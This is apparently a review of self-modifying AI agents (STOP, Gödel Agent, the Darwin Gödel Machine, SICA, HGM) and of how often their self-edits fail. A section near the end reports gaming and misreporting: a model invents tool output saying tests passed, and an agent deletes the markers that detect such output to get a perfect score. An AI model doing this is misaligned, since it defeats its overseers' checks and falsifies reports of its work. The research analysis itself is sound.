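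Suppose a learner labels points on a line as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 9 can reproduce any labelling of ten points, even a random one, so fitting ten examples perfectly is no evidence that it will label an eleventh correctly. The capacity of a family of predictors, here its VC dimension, is the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way, which is ten for polynomials of degree 9. If the learner keeps raising the degree because each step fits its data at least as well as the last, its capacity can outgrow the data.

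Wang, Dorchen and Jin call a family of predictors learnable if some number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a predictor close to the best in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from. They prove that a self-modifying system keeps this property if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach through its own edits has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough, because an endless series of single-predictor families, each with zero capacity, can have unlimited capacity when combined.

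Their acceptance rule has two parts. The new version must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K. Its error on a validation set must also be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and it counts twice because both measurements can be off. With high probability, every accepted edit therefore reduces the true error by at least the margin τ. If ε is 2 points and τ is 1 point, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points. With enough training data, the final predictor is also, with high probability, close to the best in its family. The margin also limits the number of accepted edits. If the initial error is 30% and the lowest achievable is 10%, a 1-point margin allows at most 20.

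For large models, this guarantee needs an impractical amount of data. Ignoring constant factors, ε is about √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, ε is about 10 points, so a change would have to look more than 20 points better. A neural network's capacity K generally grows with its number of weights. With K = 1 billion, the same 10-point precision would take about 100 billion validation examples.

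The theorems assume that training and validation examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that the error measure is bounded, and that the system changes one kind of component at a time, unless the capacity limit covers all the changes jointly. A self-modifying agent may well violate these assumptions, for example by choosing its own training data. However, the theorems concern worst-case guarantees, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern neural networks often generalise much better than such theory predicts. Their proof that self-modification can destroy learnability uses an agent that is directly rewarded for increasing its capacity, so it doesn't show that ordinary self-improving systems will fail in this way.

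The acceptance rule also has to stay intact when the system edits itself. An agent that gains from weakening the rule might do so, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin don't claim to have fully solved this problem. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of the error budget out of the system's reach, much as Lenat did with EURISKO's core. Both designs prevent the system from rewriting all of itself, which a Gödel machine is free to do.

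### Machine-checked proofs of software

Proof is a more realistic goal for ordinary software. Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise specification. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. A proof checker, itself a small, verified program, rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

A proof can show that a program never crashes with a memory error, because the code and the rules of the programming language determine whether such an error is possible. Whether a change makes an AI system better also depends on how a language model behaves and which tasks the system is given. A proof could show that the coding agent's test-running tool never crashes on inputs up to a certain size, but not that the agent solves more problems with the tool or avoids wasting half its time on irrelevant tests.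 Verification can therefore prevent some of the crashes that self-modification causes, but not most silent regressions. It may be more useful for the code that restores earlier versions or enforces the acceptance rule, since that code is small, rarely changes and has a job that developers can specify exactly.

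## Early language-model systems that rewrote their own scaffold: STOP and Gödel Agent

A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so it should edit programs far better than random mutation does, though it can't prove that its edits help. Two early systems used language models to try to improve their own code. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman (2023) had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, rewrite a short program whose job is to improve other programs, then repeated the experiment with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A year later, in *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) let a model edit the code of its own agent while that code was running. Today's models are much stronger, but both papers are still useful because STOP is a rare test of strong and weak models in the same loop, and *Gödel Agent* reports how often self-modification went wrong.

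### How STOP works

STOP starts with a short program called the seed improver. The seed improver takes another program and a utility function that scores that program. It prompts the language model to improve the program, scores the several versions that the model writes and returns the highest-scoring one.

Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code, but for that it needs a way to score improvers. STOP uses a "meta-utility", the average score of the programs that an improver produces on a set of tasks:

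û(I) = average over all tasks of u(I(u, s))

Here s is the starting program for a task, u is the task's utility, and I(u, s) is the new version that improver I returns. Each improver comes from applying the previous one to itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁)

Suppose the seed improver's solutions to a task score 60% on average. The improver prompts the model for ten new versions of its own code and tries each on the task. If the best version's solutions average 66%, that version becomes improver 1, which then produces the candidates for improver 2.

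STOP uses most of its computing power for testing. It runs each candidate several times to score it, and each run makes calls to the model. A single round took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls.

STOP keeps only the newest improver. Nothing guarantees that it is better than the one it replaced, so a damaged version can do the next round of editing. Zelikman acknowledges that one bad edit can lead to further deterioration.

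### The same loop with three models

The main test was a problem called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten zeros and ones, labelled by whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd. A program gets 100 labelled examples, about 5% of them mislabelled. It then has to predict the labels of 20 new strings, and guessing would get half of them right on average.

The mean score across five runs rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained at least 3%.

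GPT-3.5's seed improver initially scored higher on the task than GPT-4's, at 65% compared with 61%, mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate solutions that timed out, such as a neural network trained for a thousand passes over the data. GPT-3.5's problems began when it edited the improver.

Some of its edits damaged the improver but not the task solution. In one case, the new improver randomly replaced text in whatever code it received, with a low probability for each line. If that probability is 2%, a ten-line task solution stays unchanged 82% of the time, but a 100-line improver only 13% of the time. The meta-utility tests an improver on task solutions, which are short, so such an edit looks almost harmless. The damage appears in the next round, when the improver works on its own, longer code. Zhang and colleagues assume for the Darwin Gödel Machine that better coding scores mean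 better self-modification, and that assumption would fail in the same way here.

GPT-3.5's loop could also get stuck. When most proposed changes did harm, an improver that, because of a bug, returned its input unchanged could score highest and be selected. Such an improver also returns its own code unchanged, so self-improvement stops, although the system still runs and scores fairly well.

Mixtral was poor at improving task solutions, but its score fell more gradually than GPT-3.5's. Many of its edits were small and mostly harmless, such as rewording a prompt, improving the documentation or storing results for reuse. An editor like this can have high viability without producing any improvement.

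Five runs on one small problem are weak evidence of how much GPT-4 gains from the loop. One of the improved improvers also beat the seed on a few other small algorithmic problems, so the gain was not specific to parity. The finding that performance rose with GPT-4 but fell with another model is more convincing, because the loop and the task stayed the same.

A weak editor might still make slow progress with rollback and reliable testing. STOP's loop has neither, and its performance declined with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 succeeded in three of 25 runs, so someone who went back to the seed after every failure would need about eight runs per success. Some of the three may have been lucky scores, though, and a fresh test would be needed to tell.

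### Bad ideas and a bad score

GPT-4's proposals also varied in quality. Many were genetic algorithms, and many of those changed random characters or spliced together the text of two programs, which Zelikman judged extremely unlikely to work. Another proposal swapped round brackets for square ones, so each change was either trivial or broke the code. In these cases GPT-4 could edit code capably itself but had written a program that edited it at random. The more sensible genetic algorithms used the language model to make the mutations.

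One of the better ideas was to improve a program one function at a time. If tests can check each function separately, the model can keep the correct rewrites and retry only the others. Small edits limit how much work a mistake can ruin, much as EURISKO's short fields did.

An early version of the parity test also had a flaw in its scoring code. It calculated accuracy by counting the predictions that matched the right answers and dividing by the number of test strings. One modified program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape and scored over 1,000%. NumPy, the Python library that did the comparison, can produce such a score without reporting an error. If the predictions form a column of 20 numbers and the answers a row of 20, NumPy compares every prediction with every answer, for 400 comparisons. About half of these match even if the predictions are pure guesses, and 200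 matches divided by 20 test strings is 1,000%. The published test first puts both lists into the same shape.

A fault that inflates the score is worse for a self-improving system than a crash. A version that crashes scores zero and drops out, while a version that scores 1,000% beats every correct one and becomes the next improver. When GPT-4 revised the improver, it also often left out constraints written into the seed.

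### How Gödel Agent edits itself while running

Gödel Agent takes its name from Schmidhuber's machine but relies on test scores instead of proofs. It is written in Python, which lets a running program replace its own functions in memory, a technique called monkey patching. For example, the agent might have a function called "solver" that prompts a language model for one answer to a maths problem. The agent can write a new function that prompts for five answers and picks the most common one, and name it "solver". Later calls to "solver" then use the new code without a restart.

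The agent's four basic actions are to read its own code, test its current problem-solving procedure, rewrite any of the code, and start another round of improvement. A Python function that is already running keeps using its old code after a rewrite, so Yin and colleagues had the main procedure call itself to begin each new round. Each call runs whatever version is then in memory.

If an action causes an error, an error handler stops the remaining actions in that round and passes the error message to the next round. Suppose a new version of "solver" uses a library that the agent didn't load. Without the handler, this error could end the whole program. The handler instead gives the model the name of the missing library in the next round, so the model can add the line that loads it, and the mistake sets the agent back by one round.

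Failed edits can also be harmless. In one run on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, Gödel Agent tried six times without success to improve its use of a language model. It then replaced that part of its code with an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o edited the scaffold, and GPT-3.5, a considerably weaker model, used it to solve the problems in the final tests. In a version without restrictions, the agent scored 90.6% on the maths test below, mainly because it had begun to ask stronger models such as GPT-4o for help. The user benefits from that gain, but little of it came from better scaffold code.

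### How often Gödel Agent's edits went wrong

Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials of self-improvement on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Four trials ended unexpectedly, 92 had a temporary fall in performance, and 14 finished with a worse procedure than they started with. These groups overlap, but since 14 trials finished worse, at least 78 of the 92 that had a temporary fall finished no worse than they started.

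The falls were so common partly because the agent tests its edits only after installing them. In the algorithm Yin and colleagues published, a new version takes effect as soon as the model writes it, and nothing outside the agent enforces a return to the old one. The project's web page describes a cycle in which the agent keeps improvements and rolls back regressions, but this depends on the model noticing the lower score and deciding to restore earlier code or try something else, which it usually did. Screening each edit on a separate copy would have prevented most of the visible falls, although the agent would still have spent time on the bad edits.

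The runs that ended unexpectedly typically did so because the agent had edited the module that does the self-improvement. If the agent breaks "solver", its main procedure still works, so it can read the error message and repair the function. If it breaks the code that reads the model's replies or installs new functions, it can no longer carry out a repair, even if the model correctly identifies the error. Lenat prevented EURISKO from modifying part of its own code because of the same danger.

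Four in 100 trials is a low rate, but the risk would add up in a longer run. If every trial had 30 rounds, the maximum in the main experiments, there was about one fatal edit per 750 rounds. At that rate, only about a quarter of runs would survive 1,000 rounds. A small outside program that restarts the agent from its last working version would keep fatal edits from ending the run, and the agent would lose only the rounds since the last save.

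Yin and colleagues also measured what happens when the agent starts without some of its tools. The complete agent scored 64.2% on MGSM. Without error handling it scored 49.4%, a drop of 14.8 points and the largest from removing any one tool. Without a tool for planning before it acts, it scored 50.8%. Removing the tool for running code lowered the score by 7.1 points, and removing the tool for calling language models lowered it by 3.8. These drops were smaller because the agent could write replacements for both tools.

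The agent started from a procedure that simply asks the model to reason step by step, which scores about 28%. The complete agent improved on this by about 36 points, and the agent without error handling still improved by about 21. In this experiment, removing error handling cut the improvement by about two-fifths but did not stop it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the complete agent's score alone has a margin of error of about 3 points and differences between runs could add more uncertainty. Planning mattered almost as much as error handling, which suggests that preventing bad edits was about as valuable as recovering from them.

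Failed runs were also cheap, since a full run of 30 rounds cost about $15. If 14% of runs fail, discarding and repeating them raises the average cost of a successful run to about $17. Discarding failed runs only works if the final test can identify them, which is easy for maths problems with known answers and much harder for most of the work people want agents to do.

### How strong the editor has to be

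How strong a model must be for self-improvement to work seems to depend on how complicated the system is and how much of it the editor can break. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also edit the procedure that writes its edits. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tried to run this system with three open models but got only empty or broken patches, so it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. All three open models are presumably much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, so this result doesn't fit the fixed threshold that STOP's contrast between models could suggest, with self-improvement working for any model at least as good as GPT-4.

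Small models can have a similar problem when they revise answers instead of code. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a one-billion-parameter model failed to improve from its own feedback, and that small models frequently turned correct solutions into incorrect ones. Models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of feedback over several turns. Other studies have found improvement in models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, so there is no agreed minimum size.

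In at least one kind of self-modification, the strength of the model writing the changes seems to matter very little. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, had seven models write harness updates for the same three agents on three benchmarks. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 points. On one benchmark, the smallest editor, with nine billion parameters, produced the largest gain, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the study.

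This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that weak models ruin a self-improvement loop. The likely explanation is that Lin and colleagues allowed edits only to prompts, memories and stored instructions for particular tasks, none of which could disable the code that ran the agent or installed the next update. In STOP, each edit changed the program that would make the next edit, so mistakes could compound. If this explanation is right, developers can make a weak editor much safer by preventing it from changing the editing procedure, but that procedure would then never improve.

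*Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatically evolved scaffolds did not consistently beat spending the same computing budget on more computation for each task. A self-improvement loop can therefore run without breaking and still not be worth running.

Neither STOP nor Gödel Agent changed the weights of its language model, so the model's knowledge and judgement stayed fixed. A better scaffold could still help the model edit, for example by giving it more attempts or clearer error messages. In STOP, the edits generally became less creative over successive rounds and tended to refine an existing method, although one improver added a new search strategy as late as the seventh round. Yin and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could eventually make itself too complex for it to understand, citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Their runs, with at most 30 rounds on small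 problems, were too short to test this.

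## The Darwin Gödel Machine: how many self-edits worked

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes each edit on a copy of the agent, tests the copy, and keeps every version that still works. By contrast, STOP replaced each improver with its successor even if the successor was worse, and Gödel Agent installed its edits before testing them. Zhang and colleagues also published their logs, so other researchers can count how many edits failed.

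### How the system makes and tests an edit

The starting agent is a language model with two tools. One runs commands, and the other displays a file or overwrites it completely. Each iteration produces one new agent in four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children. If neither has children yet, it picks an agent that scores 50% about ten times as often as one that scores 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, it picks the two about equally often.
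2. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's record of a coding task that it failed, including the results of hidden tests. It then proposes one general improvement to the agent, such as a tool for changing a few lines of a file. In some iterations, the system assigns a general goal instead, such as avoiding empty answers.
3. The parent receives the proposal, written like a bug report, and edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
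4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. The system discards a child that cannot run or edit. On SWE-bench, the main benchmark, children that pass this stage attempt 50 more tasks, and the strongest go on to a total of 200.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits. Both it and o1 date from 2024. Current models are much stronger, so they would presumably break the agent less often.

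### Results over 80 iterations

In SWE-bench, an agent must fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check the fix. After 80 iterations, the best agent scored 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. The leading open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same language model. The second benchmark, Polyglot, has shorter exercises in six programming languages. The best agent solved 30.7% of the full Polyglot benchmark, up from 14.2%.

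Most of the improvements were ordinary engineering. The best SWE-bench agent could view part of a file and replace one passage without overwriting the rest. If its solution was empty or changed only test files, it tried again. After later edits, it wrote several solutions and chose among them.

Some of the measured gain was probably luck. When a search compares many agents on few tasks, the winner tends to be one that got lucky. During the Polyglot run, the best agent's score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks Zhang and colleagues used to compare agents, but it scored about 7 points lower on the full benchmark. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) describes the same effect in automated searches for scaffolds that solve competition maths problems. In every search, the winning scaffold lost more than 10% in accuracy between the problems used to pick it and a fresh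 set. The fresh set was probably harder, but simple majority voting lost only about 5%, which suggests that difficulty explains only part of the drop.

The SWE-bench score has no similar check, because the same 200 tasks were also used to pick the best agent. All 200 come from three projects: Django, Sphinx and Astropy. However, the winning agent also did well on tests that weren't used to select it. It solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice as much as the starting agent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The SWE-bench run therefore found real improvements. The agent that won the Polyglot run transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent, and was only about one point better on Polyglot when both ran on a Claude model.

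### What happens with a fixed editor or without an archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran two altered versions of the system. In the fixed-editor run, the original agent made every edit, so improvements to the agents never improved the editing. The best SWE-bench score was 39.0%, with most of the gain in the early iterations. In the no-archive run, agents still edited themselves, but the system kept only the latest version that could edit code. That run never scored above 23.3%.

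Even without an archive, the system discards any agent that can no longer edit code and tries again from the last working version. But if an edit leaves the agent working but worse, the next edit starts from the worse agent. Discarding broken agents was enough to keep the run going for 80 iterations, but the agents hardly improved.

An archive lets the system put off deciding which versions are worth keeping. Two of the winning agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that built only on improvements would have dropped them and never reached the winner by that path. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that a weaker agent can lead to better ones. A low score can also be bad luck, since the system generally scored each agent only once. The archive helps here too, because it keeps a good agent available after one bad score.

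Another variant, which always edited the highest-scoring agent so far, reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. Preferring better agents therefore added about 16 points over the no-archive run, and sometimes editing weaker ones too added about 10 more. Each figure comes from a single run, so how much each choice contributed is uncertain.

### How often edits broke the agent

In October 2026, Rong He published a reanalysis of the logs. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. From the first half of the run to the second, that share rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the original agent as editor. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% with self-editing and 23% with the original agent as editor.

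The rise from 43% to 55% could easily be chance, since each half had only about 40 attempts. The contrast between the two editors is more reliable. Across 322 attempts on both benchmarks, the fixed editor broke agents more often the higher they scored. By He's estimate, if the fixed editor has a 42% chance of producing a working child from one parent, it has only about a 22% chance with a parent that scores 10 points higher. With self-editing, the share of children that worked did not fall as parents' scores rose.

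In these runs, breakage grew as the agents improved when the original agent made all the edits, but not when the agents edited themselves. One plausible reason is that the original agent's editing tool can change an existing file only by rewriting all of it. As its descendants gain features, their files get longer, and a full rewrite has more chances to damage something. Agents that edit themselves can use the better editing tools they have acquired.

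An agent that edits itself without improving doesn't get this benefit. In the run without an archive, agents edited themselves but barely improved. By Zhang and colleagues' own count, only 32.5% of attempts in that run produced a working agent, the same as with the fixed editor, compared with 51.3% for the full system.

Whether an edit worked also depended on its goal. One of the general goals was to stop the agent from exceeding the amount of text its model can read at once. Only 18% of attempts at this goal produced a working agent that went on to the longer tests, compared with 40% of other attempts, though the 18% comes from just 34 attempts. Such edits presumably often change how the agent manages its conversation with the model, which everything else the agent does depends on.

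About half of the edits broke the agent, but finding the broken agents took only around a tenth of the budget, not counting the cost of writing the edits. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so testing each broken agent on ten tasks cost roughly $60. For the 40 or so broken agents, that comes to about $2,400 of the estimated $22,000 for the whole run.

### How much the working edits helped

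A typical edit that left the agent working repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. The mean change in score was +1.1 points in the full system and −0.7 with the fixed editor. Because the 1.1-point gain is an average over only 39 working edits, it is not clearly different from zero.

A typical edit would have gained about 12 points if it had kept its seven repairs and broken nothing. Preventing crashes could at most have doubled the number of working agents, so silent regressions may have been a much larger loss than crashes.

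The 12 points are an upper limit, because some of the repairs and losses were random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark version that Zhang and colleagues drew on. They estimated that one agent would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Many tasks can therefore switch between solved and failed without any change to the agent.

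Two working edits from the SWE-bench run were both meant to let the agent change part of a file, but one of the resulting agents scored 40.5% and the other 23.3%. The better agent's tool replaces a passage only if it appears exactly once in the file. The weaker agent's tool, when it searches for text, replaces every match, so changing "42" to "100" also turns "420" into "1000". It also rejects changes that alter the first or last three lines of a file too much, so it may reject an edit that adds several lines at the top. These flaws may not explain the whole gap, because the better agent had also inherited a tool for viewing part of a file. Neither flaw stops the agent from running, so a check for crashes would miss both.

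### Whether edits fixed the failure they came from

Each diagnosis starts from one task the parent failed, so the resulting edit might fix that task more often than the others. This is easy to test because the system picks the task at random from all the parent's failures. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves four of them. If the edit had nothing to do with the task that prompted it, that task has a 10% chance of being among the four. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of prompting tasks that the edits would be expected to fix by luck.

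He did this for 145 edits from six runs on the two benchmarks. The edits repaired the failure that prompted them 12 times, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. That shortfall could be due to chance. If diagnosing a failure had made its repair 8 percentage points more likely, the test would have had an 89% chance of detecting the effect. A large targeted effect is therefore unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one.

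The diagnoses may still have been useful. The instructions to o1 asked for a general improvement, and the agent that wrote the code never saw the failed task. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Such an edit may help with many tasks equally, and the test can't detect a benefit that all tasks share. In He's own experiments, where small models saw both the failed question and its correct answer, some fixed that failure more often than chance would predict.

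The edits were more purposeful than random mutation, since they added working tools that a random change would almost never produce. But the system had little ability to predict which edits would raise its score, and relied mainly on testing them.

### How selection can raise the score when the average edit doesn't

A score can climb from 20% to 50% even if the average edit gains nothing. Suppose every parent has two children, one 6 points better and one 6 points worse. If the better child always becomes the next parent, the score reaches 50% after five generations. This requires that edits differ in their effects, that tests can be used to distinguish better agents from worse ones, and that children inherit their parents' gains. In the logs of the full system, when two parents' measured scores differed, their children's scores differed by about 65% as much.

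He simulated each of the three SWE-bench runs 2,000 times, using the viability measured in that run and the system's actual rules for choosing parents. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero. In the full system, their effects had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the estimated real spread after subtracting test noise.

| SWE-bench run | Actual best score | Median simulated best score | Range of the middle 90% of simulations |
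|---|---|---|---|
| Self-editing with archive | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor with archive | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| Self-editing without archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The match for the full system is good, but He took the settings from the same runs that the simulation was meant to reproduce. It shows that selection would have been enough to produce the rise, but other things may also have contributed. The match for the no-archive run is weaker evidence, because He assumed in the simulation that those edits had no real effect. The flat score in that run does suggest that the average edit gained no more than about half a point, because a larger average gain would very probably have pushed the score past 23.3%.

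The estimate of test noise is another weak point. It comes from the no-archive run, whose agents solved only about a fifth of the tasks, and it implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points for each score. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, agents that solved about 35% of the tasks typically varied by 1.5 points between runs on 500 tasks. If the noise in each task is independent, that corresponds to about 4.3 points on 60 tasks. With that much noise, the real spread of the edits would be closer to 4 points than to 6.4, so selection would have had less variation to act on. Something else, such as a small average gain per edit, would then have to explain more of the rise.

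### Does self-improvement compound?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage over the fixed editor to self-improvement that builds on itself, because an agent that is better at coding is also better at editing its own code. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, concludes in its account for general readers, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that the system "speeds up its own learning" by editing its own code.

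In the logs, the gain per edit did not rise with the parent's score, and the average gain fell by about 2 points for every ten generations. These results don't support the idea that each improvement made the next one larger. Better agents may still have made better edits, because the tasks that remain unsolved are usually harder, and a better editor might be needed just to keep the gains constant.

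He found that the two editors differed in viability, with self-editing producing more working agents to select from. The analysis does not show how much of the rise came from selection. The higher viability is a form of compounding, since better agents broke their children less often, but it is limited because viability cannot exceed 100%.

The simulation gives a rough idea of how much the extra breakage mattered. With self-editing, 49% of attempts produced a working agent, and the median best score was 31 points above the starting score. With the fixed editor, 33% of attempts produced a working agent, and the median gain was 24 points. The fixed editor thus produced about a third fewer working agents per attempt, and its gain was about a quarter smaller, partly because its edits were also slightly less varied in the simulation. More breakage slowed improvement in this model, but less than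 proportionally, because selection can still find good agents in a smaller pool.

The scores are only moderate evidence that self-editing helps. On SWE-bench, the full system reached 50% and the fixed editor 39%, but simulations of the full system by He ranged widely enough to include 39%, so the gap could be due to chance. The full system also cost about $22,000 to run, compared with about $10,000 for the fixed editor, so some of its advantage may come from the extra spending.

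The evidence from Polyglot is stronger. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times, and the best agents averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The fixed editor reached 28.0% in its single run. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, unless fixed-editor runs vary much more than the others. But the Polyglot runs also had the largest difference in viability, so they fit both explanations. Distinguishing the two would take repeated runs with the same budget, ideally with both editors producing equally many working agents.

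All these figures come from 80-iteration runs of one system, with one pair of models editing the code. The reanalysis by He uses the same logs, so it tests the interpretation of the experiment but does not replicate it.

### A perfect score without a repair

Both explanations assume that a higher score means a better agent. In a further experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine found a way to raise its score without solving the problem. When the record of a task got long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its output, without calling the tool. For example, it wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed. Sakana AI notes that this invented output became part of the agent's record, so the agent later took it as proof that its code worked.

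Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to see whether it could stop its agents from imitating tool calls. The scaffold added special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so the same markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a call. Agents lost points for this, and those that never did it could earn more by using tools consistently, up to a maximum score of 2.

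One agent scored 1.67 with a real but partial fix, after its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Another reached the maximum score after only two edits. Despite an instruction not to change the markers that the scoring code used to detect invented tool output, it had removed them from the record, so the model could keep inventing output without losing points.

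Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found this kind of cheating more common when agents could see that code. They discovered the deleted markers because the archive records every change to the agents' code. But the archive could not have corrected the problem automatically, because the system ranks versions by score and the agent without markers outscored the one with the real fix.

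## Other coding agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses which agent to edit mainly by score, bases most edits on one failed task, and keeps every version that still works. Other self-editing coding agents make different choices at each of these steps. Several reach higher scores or cost less to run, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer edits fail.

### Always editing the best agent

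SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) introduced in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, starts every edit from its best version so far, which means a harmful edit wastes only one round. That best version reads the records of all earlier versions, picks an improvement and writes the next one.

SICA picks the best agent by a rating that comes half from its benchmark score, a quarter from how little it spends and a quarter from how fast it works. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks at $1 and 90 seconds each gets a rating of 0.600, while one that solves 50% at $2 and 150 seconds each gets 0.575. SICA would therefore build on the first agent, even though it solves fewer tasks.

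On 50 tasks from SWE-bench, the agent's score rose from 17% to 51% over 15 edits, but only four of the 15 new versions beat all earlier ones. Version 13 scored 27%, down from 44% for version 12. With 50 tasks, a gap of a few points could be luck, but a 17-point drop probably isn't. Version 14 then scored 53%, the highest of the run. Some edits also seem to have helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. Version 4 scored 16 points higher than version 3 on SWE-bench but 10 points lower on a set of competition-style programming problems.

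Part of the early gain came from speed. Each task had a five-minute limit, and the first agent could only change a file by overwriting all of it.

SICA improved little on hard maths and science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the agent built around it averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some components added to make the agent reason more carefully interrupted reasoning that the model already did well, which would make them silent regressions.

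Bad ideas also had lasting effects. The archive kept failed versions as a warning, but the agent still tended to propose variations on its early ideas, such as new ways to cache open files. The whole run cost about $7,000, or more than $400 per version. The published scores list one version per round, so they show harmful edits but not how many attempts failed outright. They also come from a single run.

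SICA's form of rollback has a weakness, which appeared when Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested SICA for *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After 360 of 800 planned task attempts, SICA's editing step repeatedly produced more text than its model could read, and the run got stuck in a loop. SICA always has its top-rated agent do the editing, so it may keep choosing an agent that can solve benchmark tasks but can't complete an edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes edits weaker agents too, so it would eventually try another agent.

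### Judging an agent by its descendants

A high-scoring agent can also be a poor starting point if its edits tend to produce weak agents. Wang and colleagues therefore define an agent's "clade-metaproductivity" (CMP) as the expected score, when the search ends, of the best agent in its clade (the agent itself and all its descendants). They prove that knowing the exact CMP would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions if proofs use no resources and tests are repeatable.

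Nobody can know the exact CMP in advance, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it:

estimated CMP = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 8 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 24 of 40. The combined results give A an estimate of 14/50, or 28%, and B an estimate of 28/50, or 56%, so HGM will usually edit B. HGM sometimes picks an agent with a lower estimate, especially one with few test results.

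HGM also tests agents one task at a time and gives most of the tests to agents that are doing well. After 800 tests, it has created about 55 agents and tested each about 15 times on average, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives every working agent at least 60 tests. A broken agent in HGM should use up only a few tests before the system moves on, though this doesn't reduce how often agents break.

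Wang and colleagues tested the measure by checking how well it correlated with the score of each agent's best descendant. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.78 for the CMP estimate in HGM's run. For an agent's own score, it was 0.29 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run and 0.44 in SICA's. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.63 for HGM, 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.27 for SICA. To avoid making the test circular, they excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from HGM's estimate.

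These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, HGM's lead over SICA shrinks on SWE-bench, where the correlations are 0.51 and 0.44, but grows on Polyglot. Each correlation also comes from a different set of agents. So the evidence that benchmark scores are weak predictors of how well an agent's descendants perform is stronger than the evidence for how much better CMP is.

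With 800 tests per system, HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. HGM used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. On Polyglot, HGM used 347 CPU-hours, SICA 572 and the Darwin Gödel Machine 2,385. Much of this saving probably comes from starting a new edit or test as soon as a processor is free. It can't come from running fewer tests on broken agents, because each system ran the same number of tests. The experiments cost about $5,000 in total.

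Ren, Rong and colleagues later ran both systems three times on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro (*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, 2026). HGM averaged 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%, each with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. HGM was again much faster, taking about 16 hours compared with 43.

CMP could reduce breakage indirectly. If an agent's edits often damage its children, the children's failures lower the agent's CMP estimate, and HGM edits that agent less often. But the comparisons cover scores and computing time, so they don't show whether a larger share of edits worked.

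### Giving the editor more than one failure

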